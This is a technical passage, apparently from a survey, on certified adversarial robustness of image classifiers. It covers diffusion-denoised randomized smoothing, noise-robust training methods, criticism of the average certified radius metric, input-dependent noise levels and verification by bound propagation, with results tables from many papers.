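A later experiment in the same paper suggests that the damage comes from the fresh noise, not the number of steps. Carlini and colleagues tried a sampler that takes 18 steps without adding noise. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.0, it raised the accuracy of an unchanged Wide-ResNet, a standard image network, from 35.8% to 53.8%, but raised that of a stronger classifier, a vision transformer (ViT), only from 50.8% to 54.0%. These accuracies were measured on denoised images and are not certified, and the sampler runs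 the diffusion model 35 times per noisy copy instead of once.

Another way to limit the damage is to denoise each noisy copy several times with different random noise and take a vote over the results. DensePure (Xiao and colleagues) does this with the full multi-step process. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) tests DensePure alongside its own method, which starts from pure noise and pulls the picture slightly towards the input at each step. Every pull gives an attacker some influence over the result, so the method uses the theory of differential privacy to cap the total at the influence an attacker would have if noise σ were added once. The formula for the radius stays the same.

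They compared the methods on 250 ImageNet images by accuracy at radius zero, the share of images the system classified correctly without abstaining. At σ = 1.0, Carlini and colleagues' single-step method was best, with 62.0%. At σ = 1.5 it reached 38.4%, while DensePure reached 45.6% and the guided method 46.8%, each with five votes. The difference between those two is three images. Multi-step methods therefore seem to help only at noise levels where all the methods lose most of their accuracy, and they take many times more computation.

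### How free the robustness is

Carlini and colleagues call their robustness free because they used a denoiser and a classifier that others had already trained, with no further training. Much of the result comes from the quality of the classifier. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *DiffSmooth*, repeated the method with an ordinary ResNet-50 in place of BEiT and certified 49.0% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5 and 33.0% at 1.0. So roughly 16 points of the rise from Salman and colleagues' 33% to 71.1% at radius 0.5 come from the better denoiser, and 22 from the better classifier.

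In the same evaluation, a ResNet-50 trained on noisy images and used without a denoiser certified 48.6% at radius 0.5 and 37.0% at 1.0. With the same architecture, the diffusion model matches training on noisy images at the smaller radius and does worse at the larger one. A BEiT fine-tuned on noisy images reached 70.2% and 51.8% without a denoiser, which is also close to Carlini and colleagues' result. The denoiser's main advantage is that an owner can use a very good classifier without changing it.

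The training data matter too. Unlike most of the rival methods, the BEiT classifier was trained on a much larger image collection than the standard ImageNet training set. The diffusion model was trained on ImageNet itself, so an owner whose classifier classifies X-rays would need a diffusion model for X-rays, and training one takes far more work than fine-tuning a classifier.

Inference is slow for everyone who uses this method. Carlini and colleagues report that denoising and classifying takes 1.5 seconds per image on an A100 graphics card, with 32 images in a batch. A certificate needs 10,000 noisy copies of an image, so it takes about eight minutes if the 1.5 seconds covers a whole batch. Zhang and colleagues' measurements fit this reading. On an RTX A6000 card, they needed 553 seconds to denoise 10,000 copies of one ImageNet image and 11 seconds to classify them with a ResNet-50. At that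 rate, certifying 1,000 test images takes six and a half days on one card.

A prediction without a radius needs fewer copies, but 100 of them would still take almost 6 seconds, compared with the 0.15 seconds that Cohen and colleagues reported for smoothing without a denoiser. *LipNeXt* calls the computation required for certification by randomized smoothing prohibitive in general, and a diffusion model multiplies that computation by about 50. On CIFAR-10, where the images and networks are smaller, Carlini and colleagues processed 825 noisy copies per second, so a certificate with 100,000 copies takes about two minutes.

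### Fine-tuning the classifier on denoised images

Denoised images are blurrier than the photographs a classifier was trained on. Fine-tuning the classifier on images noised and denoised in the same way can correct for this. The classifier is then no longer used off the shelf, but the extra training is small compared with the original training of either the classifier or the denoiser.

Carlini and colleagues used CIFAR-10 to separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of extra data. The diffusion model and the Wide-ResNet were trained only on CIFAR-10, while the ViT was first trained on a larger dataset. The table gives certified accuracy at each radius, using the best noise level for that radius, and clean accuracy at σ = 0.25.

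| Classifier | Extra data | Fine-tuned on denoised images | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.25 | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet | no | no | 83.8% | 70.6% | 55.7% | 26.1% |
| ViT | yes | no | 88.1% | 76.7% | 63.0% | 32.1% |
| Wide-ResNet | no | yes | 85.9% | 76.7% | 63.8% | 36.4% |
| ViT | yes | yes | 91.2% | 79.3% | 65.5% | 35.5% |

Fine-tuning raised the Wide-ResNet from 70.6% to 76.7% at radius 0.25, the same as the ViT without fine-tuning. At radius 1.0, the fine-tuned Wide-ResNet was the best of the four. Extra data apparently help mainly by making a classifier less sensitive to the denoiser's flaws, and a short period of training on those flaws has the same effect. The ViT still has higher clean accuracy.

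Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, describe these flaws more precisely. If the real noise is ε and the diffusion model's estimate of it is ε̂, the denoised image is

x̂ = x + σ(ε − ε̂).

The classifier therefore receives the original image plus the denoiser's estimation error, multiplied by the noise level. This change in inputs between training and use is called covariate shift. On 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, the distance between the original and denoised versions grew as σ rose, both in pixel values and on a scale that imitates human judgements of similarity.

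Fine-tuning on randomly chosen noise mostly shows the classifier typical errors. Hedayatnia and colleagues argue that it should also practise on the bad ones, and they add one step to the fine-tuning:

1. Draw random noise, add it to a training image and denoise the result.
2. Compute how the classifier's error responds to each noise value, and move every noise value a small fixed amount in the direction that raises the error.
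3. Denoise the image again with the altered noise, and train the classifier to label it correctly.

This resembles adversarial training, except that the search changes the noise the defender adds. The denoiser's weights stay fixed, and certification still uses ordinary Gaussian noise, so the theorem applies unchanged.

The ImageNet tests used a smaller BEiT classifier with 87 million parameters. At radius 1.0, certified accuracy was 54% for the unchanged classifier, 59% after fine-tuning on random noise and 64% after fine-tuning on the harder noise. At radius 3.0 it was 13%, 22% and 29%. The tests covered only 100 images, so the rise from 59% to 64% is five images. On 500 CIFAR-10 images, a ResNet-110's certified accuracy at radius 1.0 also rose, from 23.0% to 42.8% after fine-tuning on random noise and 46.6% with the harder noise. Most of that gain came from fine-tuning on denoised images,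 rather than from the harder noise.

### Adding a second, smaller dose of noise

*DiffSmooth* classifies each denoised image many times, because classifying takes only 11 seconds per certified image while denoising takes 553. It adds fresh noise, usually less than in the first step, to 21 copies of the denoised image and averages the classifier's probabilities over them. The class with the highest average counts as one vote in the usual certificate. For a ResNet-50, this raised the total time per certified image from 564 to 776 seconds.

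The classifier must be trained on noisy images so that it can handle the second dose of noise. For the main ImageNet result, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a large BEiT on noisy images for 30 epochs (passes through the training set). With σ = 0.25, the system certified 77.2% of images at radius 0.5, compared with 71.1% for Carlini and colleagues.

The parts of the system depend on each other. When Zhang and colleagues put the noise-trained BEiT behind the denoiser without the second dose of noise, it certified only 60.2% at radius 0.5. A network trained on noisy images does poorly on the smooth, blurry images the denoiser produces, and the second dose makes them more like its training data. Without the denoiser, the second dose only makes a noisy image noisier. With a ResNet-50 at σ = 0.5, it reduced certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 45.2% to 23.8%.

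The method can also save time. With 2,000 denoised copies and five noisy versions of each, the classifier still runs 10,000 times, but the diffusion model runs a fifth as often as in Carlini and colleagues' system. Certified accuracy for this version was 75.6% at radius 0.5 and 60.0% at 1.0, but at 1.5 it fell from 53.0% to 40.1%. With only 2,000 votes, the largest radius that can be certified at σ = 0.5 is about 1.35, so radius 1.5 requires more noise.

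The next table compares the three diffusion-based systems on ImageNet at equal noise levels. Each row describes two versions of a system, one with σ = 0.5 and one with σ = 1.0. The system that adds noise twice adds half as much the second time.

| System | Images tested | Clean, σ = 0.5 | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1.0 | Certified at 1.5 | Clean, σ = 1.0 | Certified at 2.0 | Certified at 3.0 |
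|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues, classifier unchanged | 1,000 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 60.0% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| *DiffSmooth*, classifier fine-tuned on noise | 500 | 79.2% | 71.8% | 63.2% | 52.8% | 61.4% | 37.6% | 22.6% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, classifier fine-tuned on denoised images | 100 | 79% | 74% | 64% | 56% | 68% | 40% | 29% |

The last row has the highest certified accuracy at every radius, and its classifier is the smallest of the three. But with 100 images, a figure such as 64% has a margin of error of about plus or minus nine points, so the table doesn't show that the last system is better than the second. At radius 1.5, both beat the unchanged classifier by too much for chance to explain. At radius 0.5, the best result is still the 77.2% that Zhang and colleagues obtained with σ = 0.25, a noise level that Hedayatnia and colleagues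 did not test on ImageNet.

### Working without training images

Fine-tuning needs images, and so does training a diffusion model. In *Adversarial Robustification via Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2024) wanted to certify a classifier when the user has only the class names. They used the denoiser from a text-to-image model trained on a very broad collection of images.

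Randomized smoothing adds noise to an image's pixels, so Choi and colleagues chose a text-to-image model that works on pixels directly. The best-known models, such as Stable Diffusion, are unsuitable because they remove noise from a compressed representation of the image. The chosen model generates a small picture and then enlarges it with a second diffusion model. Choi and colleagues use only the enlarging model, reasoning that it has learned to preserve what is in a picture instead of making up new content.

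The enlarging model takes two inputs, the noisy image and a blurry small version scaled up. Choi and colleagues use the noisy image for both, and give the model a noise level for the second input that is higher than the true one, which makes the model rely less on fine detail. With CLIP, a classifier that matches images to written descriptions, this adjustment raised certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5 from 25.2% to 29.6%.

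They then generate a few synthetic pictures from the class names and fine-tune both the denoiser and the classifier on them. This brought CLIP to 34.2% at radius 0.5, compared with 30.2% for Carlini and colleagues' method with its ImageNet diffusion model. An ordinary ResNet-50 reached 50.4% at radius 0.5 and 34.0% at 1.0, slightly above the 49.2% and 33.2% for the ImageNet diffusion model. Carlini and colleagues' classifiers were not fine-tuned, unlike the other two systems in these comparisons. Without fine-tuning, the text-to-image denoiser was a little worse than theirs.

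Across eight standard collections of pictures, including food, pets and cars, CLIP with this method certified an average of 44.5% at radius 0.5. It did much worse on specialized images, certifying 11.0% of satellite photographs, 5.8% of images in a skin-disease collection and 4.3% in a collection of diseased crops. This is partly because CLIP classifies only 42.6%, 27.3% and 20.9% of these images correctly even without any noise or attack.

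## Training the base classifier to withstand noise

A developer can keep the same certificate and train the classifier to handle noisy images, instead of first removing the noise with a denoiser. At a fixed noise level σ, the certified radius σΦ⁻¹(pA) depends only on pA, the share of noisy copies that the base classifier assigns to its top class. At σ = 1.0, a radius of 0.5 requires a pA of 69%, a radius of 1.0 requires 84%, and a radius of 3.0 requires 99.87%. Each training method is meant to raise the correct class's share.

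Cohen and colleagues used the simplest method, Gaussian augmentation, which adds fresh noise δ to each training image x and minimizes the usual cross-entropy loss, −log F_y(x + δ), where F_y is the probability that the network gives the correct class y. This works well while the network still misclassifies many noisy copies, but progress slows as the votes become unanimous. When the correct class has 99% of the votes, only one noisy copy in a hundred produces a mistake to learn from. The last 1% matters because going from 99% to 99.9% raises the radius from 2.33σ to 3.09σ.

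### Attacking the smoothed classifier during training

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, find more useful mistakes by moving the image before adding the noise. Their method, SmoothAdv, searches within a distance ε of x for the point x′ that maximizes

−log(average over δ of F_y(x′ + δ)).

Cohen and colleagues had tried a similar attack that took the logarithm before the average, and found it ineffective. Suppose, for example, that there are only two noisy copies. One attack leaves the correct class with a probability of 0.99 on the first copy and 0.0001 on the second, while another lowers both to 0.3. If the logarithm comes first, the losses are 4.6 and 1.2, so the search chooses the first attack, even though the average probability stays near one half. If the average comes first, the losses are 0.7 and 1.2,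 so the search chooses the second attack, which does more damage to the smoothed classifier.

Each training step then works as follows:

1. Draw between one and eight noise patterns.
2. Move the image a few steps in the direction that raises the loss, estimating the average from these patterns.
3. Add the same patterns to the attacked image, and train the network to label the resulting copies correctly.

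The attacked image lies closer than x to the region that the base classifier mislabels, so the classifier mislabels more of its noisy copies. The smoothing theorem limits how many more. With σ = 0.5 and 99% of the votes correct at x, an attack of length 0.5 can raise the share of errors from 1% to at most about 9%.

Attacking the base classifier without noise, as ordinary adversarial training does, gave noticeably smaller certificates. With SmoothAdv, certified accuracy on ImageNet rose from 49% to 56% at radius 0.5, from 37% to 45% at 1.0 and from 12% to 20% at 3.0, with the same ResNet-50 architecture as Cohen and colleagues used. On CIFAR-10 it rose from 22% to 38% at radius 1.0. Each figure comes from the best of many trained models at that radius. SmoothAdv's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was higher than the accuracy that Cohen and colleagues' classifiers kept under real attacks, so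 the improvement can't come from the proof alone. Clean accuracy on ImageNet at σ = 1.0 fell from 44% to 40%.

### Using the radius as the loss

Searching for attacks is slow. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *MACER*, avoid it by training directly on a formula for the radius. Votes are counts, which have no useful gradient, so they replace the share of votes for each class c with ẑ_c, the network's average probability for that class over several noisy copies. The smoothing theorem also holds for these averages. For an image with correct class y and strongest rival b, the loss is

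−log ẑ_y + (λσ/2) · max(γ − ξ, 0), where ξ = Φ⁻¹(ẑ_y) − Φ⁻¹(ẑ_b).

The first term is the ordinary classification loss. In the second, σξ/2 is the radius, so a larger radius means a smaller loss. The number λ sets the weight of the radius, and γ sets the point beyond which a larger radius no longer reduces the loss. The second term applies only when the smoothed classifier gives the right answer.

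With σ = 0.5, ẑ_y = 0.9 and ẑ_b = 0.05, ξ is 2.93 and the radius is 0.73. The derivative of Φ⁻¹ is 5.7 at 0.9 and 9.7 at 0.05. Zhai and colleagues used λ = 4 at this noise level on CIFAR-10, so λσ/2 is 1, and the gradient of the second term pushes ẑ_y up with a strength of 5.7 and ẑ_b down with a strength of 9.7. If a training step moves one percentage point of probability from the rival to the correct class, the radius grows from 0.73 to about 0.77.

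The derivative of Φ⁻¹ grows rapidly as the probability approaches 1, from about 37 at 0.99 to about 300 at 0.999, which would make training unstable. The limit γ switches off the second term before the gradient can grow without bound. Zhai and colleagues chose γ = 8, which switches the term off at a radius of 4σ, slightly beyond the 3.81σ that can be certified with 100,000 samples.

Training with MACER on ImageNet at σ = 0.25 took 118 hours on four P100 graphics cards, compared with 193 hours for SmoothAdv and 54 for Gaussian augmentation. It certified 57% of images at radius 0.5, about the same as SmoothAdv. At radius 3.0, with σ = 1.0, MACER certified 14%, compared with SmoothAdv's 20%.

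### Making the noisy copies agree

A class wins a vote if it has the highest probability, even if that probability is not close to 1. If a network gives the correct class 60% on every noisy copy, that class wins all the votes and the radius is the largest possible. Jeong and Shin (2020), in *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, therefore train the network to make similar predictions across noisy copies. Their loss is the Gaussian augmentation loss plus λ times the cross-entropy between the prediction on each noisy copy and the average prediction over the copies. The added term is small when the copies agree and the average prediction clearly favours one class.

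Two noisy copies per image are enough. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, training took 8.7 hours on one card, compared with 14.1 for MACER and 23.1 for SmoothAdv. On ImageNet at σ = 1.0, certified accuracy at radius 3.0 rose from 12% to 18%, while clean accuracy fell from 44% to 41%. The extra term does not depend on whether the agreed answer is right. In tests on handwritten digits with a large λ, the smoothed classifier often reached the maximum radius on every input while its accuracy fell to chance.

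SmoothMix (Jeong et al., 2021) addresses overconfidence. It attacks the smoothed classifier, blends the original image with the attacked version, and trains the network to become less certain as the blend moves away from the original.

Ensembles make the votes more consistent by averaging several networks. Suppose the correct class's lead over its rival under noise is normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation s. The correct class wins whenever the lead is above zero, so pA = Φ(m/s) and the radius is σm/s. Averaging similar networks leaves m about the same and reduces s. With ten networks whose variations have a correlation of 0.5, s falls by about a quarter and the radius grows by about a third. Horváth and others used this effect in a method known as boosting. Their ten-network ensemble certified 52.4% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.75, compared with 32% for a single network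 with Gaussian augmentation, but each certificate takes ten times as long. DRT, another ensemble method, trains its networks together to have different weaknesses, so that a single change is less likely to make them all err.

### How average certified radius can mislead

A training method can enlarge the certified radius on some images while no longer certifying others at all, so one classifier may be better at small radii and another at large ones. To rank such classifiers, Zhai and colleagues introduced the average certified radius, which is the mean radius over the test set, with misclassified images counting as zero. Many later papers adopted it. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 13 papers from leading conferences between 2020 and 2024. Seven had claimed the best result so far based on this average, although they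 had not improved certified accuracy at every radius.

They object that gains on easy images raise the average far more than equal gains on hard ones. Raising an image from 99% to 99.9% of the votes adds about as much to the average as raising another from no votes to 76%, while raising an image from 10% to 49% adds nothing.

A classifier that always gives the same answer shows how far this can go. On a test set with two equally common classes, it is right half the time and wins every vote on those images. A competing classifier is right on every image with 90% of the votes. At σ = 1 and an error rate of 0.1%, the average radii are:

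- With 50 noisy copies per image, 0.565 for the constant classifier and 0.544 for the other.
- With 100 copies, 0.750 and 0.756.
- With 200 copies, 0.913 and 0.909.

Beyond 200 copies, the constant classifier stays ahead even though it is useless, because additional unanimous votes keep raising its radius, while the other classifier's radius can't exceed 1.28. The ranking therefore depends on the number of copies.

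Sun and colleagues then tested whether a method could reach a record average by concentrating on easy images. They started with Gaussian augmentation. Partway through training, they discarded images on which the network did badly, showed it images with a large radius more often, and altered the noise on easy images until the network made a mistake. They discarded 20% of the CIFAR-10 training images at σ = 0.5 and 42% at σ = 1.0.

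The table gives their CIFAR-10 results at σ = 0.5. CAT-RS, a 2023 method that uses different losses for easy and hard images, held the previous record.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.25 | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1.0 | Certified at 1.5 | Average radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian augmentation | 68.7% | 57.6% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 9.4% | 0.562 |
| MACER | 64.7% | 57.4% | 49.5% | 34.0% | 19.2% | 0.680 |
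| SmoothAdv | 65.3% | 57.8% | 49.9% | 33.7% | 19.5% | 0.684 |
| Consistency | 64.1% | 57.6% | 50.3% | 35.9% | 22.6% | 0.716 |
| SmoothMix | 60.6% | 55.2% | 49.3% | 37.6% | 26.4% | 0.738 |
| CAT-RS | 62.3% | 56.8% | 50.5% | 38.5% | 27.1% | 0.757 |
| Easy images only | 59.3% | 54.8% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 29.0% | 0.760 |

The easy-image method has the highest average radius and the lowest clean accuracy. Its average radius was also the highest at the other two noise levels. The older methods show a milder version of the same pattern, since all have lower clean accuracy than Gaussian augmentation. Sun and colleagues also measured how strongly each training image influenced the network's weights. Easy images had about half as much influence as hard ones with Gaussian augmentation, but more than four times as much with CAT-RS.

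The gains at large radii are still real, and Sun and colleagues accept that the field has made progress. Discarding hard images can also do little harm. At σ = 0.5, discarding alone left clean accuracy almost unchanged, at 68.4%, and raised certified accuracy at every radius from 0.25 upwards, probably because the classifier would have lost most of those images anyway. At σ = 1.0, it reduced clean accuracy from 51.5% to 46.8%. But a single average hides such losses. Sun and colleagues give the example of a face-recognition system that scores well but never learns some difficult faces.

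They recommend reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius or the full distribution of vote shares. The full distribution lets a user estimate certified accuracy for a different number of samples without running the network again.

### Where trained classifiers beat a denoiser

Carlini and colleagues' diffusion denoiser beat all of these methods on ImageNet at small radii, but its lead was gone by radius 1.5, where both it and SmoothAdv certified 38% of images. At radius 3.0, the denoiser certified 13.1%, while SmoothAdv certified 20% with a much smaller classifier and the DRT ensemble certified 23.4%.

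Large radii require strong noise and almost unanimous votes. At σ = 1.0, a radius of 3.0 allows about one wrong answer in 740 noisy copies. An unchanged classifier receives only the denoised image, so it cannot detect the denoiser's mistakes. A classifier trained on noise works from the noisy image itself, and its training penalizes even occasional wrong answers. In a small test by Hedayatnia and colleagues, fine-tuning the classifier more than doubled certified accuracy at this radius, so leaving it unchanged was probably a major reason for the low accuracy.

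Pretraining on other data does not by itself fix low certified accuracy at large radii. Salman, Yang and colleagues pretrained a SmoothAdv network on ImageNet and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. This raised certified accuracy from 73% to 80% at radius 0.25 but left it at 38% at radius 1.0.

Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, designed a form of pretraining for noisy inputs. It borrows the noise schedule of a diffusion model but never generates a picture:

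1. Add the same noise pattern to an image at two neighbouring strengths.
2. Train the network to give the two versions similar internal representations, and to keep them distinct from the representations of other images.
3. Repeat this at strengths from almost zero to far above those used in certification.

This links each noise level to the next weaker one, which draws the representation of a very noisy image towards that of the clean original. A second loss compares altered versions of clean images and keeps the network from learning trivial representations. Lei and colleagues then fine-tune the network on labelled images, separately for each noise level, with a loss like Jeong and Shin's. They had struggled to train this kind of network, a vision transformer, from scratch with that loss, but training went smoothly after the pretraining.

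The next table gives their ImageNet comparison, with the best noise level for each radius. The denoiser's classifier has as many parameters as the smaller pretrained network. Its time is for 10,000 noisy copies, and the other times are for 100,000.

| System | Time per certificate | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1.0 | Certified at 1.5 | Certified at 2.0 | Certified at 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
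| Gaussian augmentation | 1 min 20 s | 49.0% | 37.0% | 29.0% | 19.0% | 15.0% |
| MACER | 1 min 20 s | 57.0% | 43.0% | 31.0% | 25.0% | 18.0% |
| SmoothMix | 1 min 20 s | 50.0% | 43.0% | 38.0% | 26.0% | 24.0% |
| Boosting | 4 min | 57.0% | 44.6% | 38.4% | 28.6% | 24.6% |
| Diffusion denoiser | 3 min 52 s | 61.0% | 41.4% | 28.0% | 21.2% | 17.2% |
| Pretrained network, smaller | 53 s | 63.0% | 45.6% | 34.8% | 28.0% | 22.6% |
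| Pretrained network, deeper | 1 min 41 s | 64.0% | 51.2% | 40.0% | 32.6% | 25.0% |

With 10,000 copies, the smaller pretrained network takes 6 seconds per certificate, while the denoiser takes nearly 40 times as long. The deeper network has the highest certified accuracy in the table at every radius. At small radii, though, a very good classifier can make up for the denoiser's weaknesses. At radius 0.5, Carlini and colleagues' system with the much larger BEiT had a certified accuracy seven points higher than the deeper pretrained network's.

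### A different noise level for each input

All these methods use one noise level, σ, for every input, although the level that gives the largest radius varies widely from image to image. Choosing σ separately for each input could increase the radius, but an attacker who changes the input may also change which σ is chosen.

The usual formula for the certified radius can give a false certificate when the system chooses σ separately for each input. For example, suppose a classifier of single numbers returns "cat" between −0.1 and 0.1 and "dog" everywhere else. If the system chooses σ = 1 for the input 1, "dog" gets 95% of the votes and the formula gives a radius of 1.66. The input 0 is within that radius, but if the system chooses σ = 0.05 there, "cat" gets 95% of the votes. The certificate only proves that the answer stays the same within the radius while σ stays at 1.

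*Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) gives a counterexample to an earlier method that adjusts σ to enlarge the radius. Researchers had tried to repair such methods by giving every later input that falls in a test input's certified region the same answer as that test input. The system must then store all its past inputs, and its answers depend on their order.

In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) proved that the usual certificate remains valid if the noise level σ is constant within some distance Rσ of the input. An attack shorter than Rσ doesn't change σ, so the usual argument applies. If the classification has a radius Rc at that noise level, the system's certified radius is the smaller of Rσ and Rc.

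Choosing among a few noise levels is itself a classification problem, so randomized smoothing can certify the choice as well. The procedure has four steps:

1. Add noise at a fixed level, such as 1.0, and let a first smoothed classifier choose σ from a short list, such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0.
2. Certify that choice, which gives Rσ.
3. Classify the image with a second smoothed classifier at the chosen σ, which gives Rc.
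4. Return the class with the smaller of the two radii.

Either certificate can fail by chance, so each gets half of the permitted error rate of 0.1%. This barely reduces the radius. For example, with 99% of 100,000 votes at σ = 1, it falls from 2.290 to 2.288.

To train the first classifier, Sun, Mao and Vechev measure each training image's radius at every noise level on the list, using only 100 noisy copies. Choosing the wrong level matters little if its radius is close to the best one, so they train on graded labels that favour levels with larger radii. They also add consistency regularization, since a small Rσ would cap the final radius. The second classifier is Carlini and colleagues' denoised classifier, which they can fine-tune on the chosen noise levels. Each level can have its own model.

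The table shows results on ImageNet with 10,000 noisy copies. The cascade is an earlier method that chooses the largest noise level at which it can certify the input.

| System | Noise level | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1.0 | Certified at 1.5 | Certified at 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoiser, classifier unchanged | 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| Denoiser, classifier unchanged | 1.0 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
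| Cascade, fine-tuned | 0.5 or 1.0 | 75.0% | 55.8% | 41.0% | 30.8% | 25.2% |
| Dual smoothing, classifier unchanged | 0.5 or 1.0 | 67.8% | 54.6% | 40.4% | 28.0% | 15.6% |
| Dual smoothing, fine-tuned | 0.5 or 1.0 | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

Fine-tuned dual smoothing certifies 7 percentage points more than the cascade at radius 1.0 and 8 points fewer at radius 2.0. On CIFAR-10 it beats the cascade by about 6 points at radii 0.5 and 0.75. A fixed noise level is often better than dual smoothing. On ImageNet, the unchanged classifier at σ = 0.5 beats dual smoothing at every radius up to 1.5, and the one at σ = 1.0 beats it at radius 2.0. Dual smoothing's advantage is that one system gives useful certificates over the whole range, with clean accuracy close to that of the less noisy system. A user who knows in advance which radius matters would do better with a fixed noise level.

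On CIFAR-10, certification took 22.6 seconds per image, compared with 14.1 for ordinary smoothing. Training takes more computation. Measuring the radii of the ImageNet training images took 42 hours on 128 graphics cards.

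## Training a network so that its weights can be verified

Unlike randomized smoothing, verification tries to prove something about the network itself, using its weights. It matters most against attackers who may change every pixel slightly, since smoothing gives weak certificates under the l-infinity norm. For an image x of class y, the margin over a rival class is the score of y minus the score of that rival. The verifier looks for a lower bound on each margin that holds for every permitted change to x. If the bounds for all rivals are above zero, no permitted change can make the network misclassify x.

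### Bounding the margin, then splitting into cases

The difficulty comes from the ReLU units, which output their input z when z is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose the verifier calculates that z stays between −1 and 3 under every permitted change. The ReLU is then unstable, because an attacker may be able to switch it on or off.

The verifier alpha-beta-CROWN encloses the output of such a unit between two straight lines. The upper line is 0.75(z + 1), which joins the correct outputs at the two ends. The lower line is αz, where α can be any slope from 0 to 1. With a pair of lines for every unstable ReLU, the verifier can work backwards from the margin to find a linear function of the pixels that is a lower bound on it. Computing the worst case of this function takes only the arithmetic used earlier for the linear classifier. The verifier then adjusts all the slopes α to raise the bound.

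If the bound is still below zero, the verifier picks an unstable ReLU and splits the problem into two cases. In one, z is at least zero and the unit outputs z, and in the other, z is at most zero and the unit outputs zero. The verifier adds each case's condition to the calculation through a multiplier β and computes a tighter bound. It stops splitting a case once the bound is above zero and splits the others again. With unlimited time, this process would settle every image, but 50 unstable ReLUs can produce up to 2⁵⁰ cases, about 10¹⁵.

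Teams compare such programs in an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that alpha-beta-CROWN won, solving 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track by either a proof or a successful attack. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

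The 94% success rate is for the competition's problems, which cover aircraft control, power grids and databases as well as images, and many of the image networks had robust or certified training. It therefore doesn't mean that a verifier can certify 94% of the images an ordinary network classifies. Size alone doesn't rule out a proof, though, since the winner proved all 18 problems for VGG-16, an older ImageNet network with 138 million weights. Those problems range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 values.

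Most existing image classifiers are much harder to verify at the radii that researchers usually study. In *CTBENCH*, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 72.4% of test images correctly under strong attacks with an l-infinity limit of 2/255. A verifier similar to alpha-beta-CROWN spent up to 1,000 seconds on each of the first ten images and certified none. An ordinarily trained network should do even worse. Attacks succeed on far more of its images, so fewer can be certified. *CTBENCH* also found that, on handwritten digits, such a network has a larger share of unstable ReLUs, so the verifier has more cases to check.

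### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is a much cruder method, and its main use is in training. It gives every value in the network an interval with a centre c and a radius r. For the pixels, c is the image and r is the attacker's limit ε, which describes an l-infinity attack exactly. A linear layer with weights W and biases b turns these into

c′ = Wc + b and r′ = |W|r,

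where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The radius uses absolute values because the attacker can raise inputs with positive weights and lower those with negative ones.

For example, a unit with weights 2 and −3 and no bias receives two inputs with centres 0.5 and 0.2, each with radius 0.1. Its value has centre 2×0.5 − 3×0.2 = 0.4 and radius 2×0.1 + 3×0.1 = 0.5, so it lies between −0.1 and 0.9.

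A ReLU never decreases as its input rises, so applying it to both ends of the interval is enough:

l = max(0, c − r) and u = max(0, c + r).

The new centre is (l + u)/2 and the new radius is (u − l)/2. In the example, the interval becomes 0 to 0.9. The whole calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

Interval arithmetic takes little computation because it ignores how the values in a layer depend on one another. For example, ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x + 1) is always zero. For x between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic gives both ReLUs the interval from 0 to 2, with centre 1 and radius 1. The output weights are 1 and −1, so the output has centre 0 and radius 1 + 1 = 2. Its interval is therefore −2 to 2, as if one copy could be 2 while the other was 0. Linear bounds preserve the dependence on x, so here they give exactly zero.

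Networks that compute the same function can have different intervals. Changing the output weights to 0.1 and −0.1 still gives zero for every x but narrows the interval to [−0.2, 0.2], and setting both to zero makes it exact. Ordinary training doesn't distinguish between these networks because its loss depends only on their outputs. A loss based on the interval falls as the useless weights shrink, so a bound that is poor for an existing network can still be a good training signal for a new one.

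### Training on the bound

Certified training replaces the network's margins in the usual cross-entropy loss with their guaranteed lower bounds. Suppose an image has two rival classes with margins of 3 and 2. The ordinary loss is log(1 + e⁻³ + e⁻²), or about 0.17. If the intervals guarantee margins of only 1 and −0.5 under attack, the certified loss is log(1 + e⁻¹ + e^0.5), or about 1.10. No permitted attack can raise the ordinary loss above the certified loss. Reducing the certified loss makes the network more robust and its intervals tighter.

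Starting at the full attack size usually fails. The intervals widen from layer to layer, and an untrained network's final intervals are so wide that the easiest way to reduce the loss is to switch units off. In their account of the standard procedure, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, describe a gradual start:

1. Draw small initial weights that keep the intervals from exploding.
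2. Train with the ordinary loss for a few epochs, the warm-up.
3. Raise ε from zero to its final value over many epochs, exponentially for the first quarter of this ramp-up and linearly after that.
4. Continue at the full ε until training ends.

During the ramp-up, the original IBP training also moved gradually from the ordinary loss to the certified loss. It used κ × ordinary loss + (1 − κ) × certified loss, with κ falling from 1 to 0.

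### Keeping ReLUs stable

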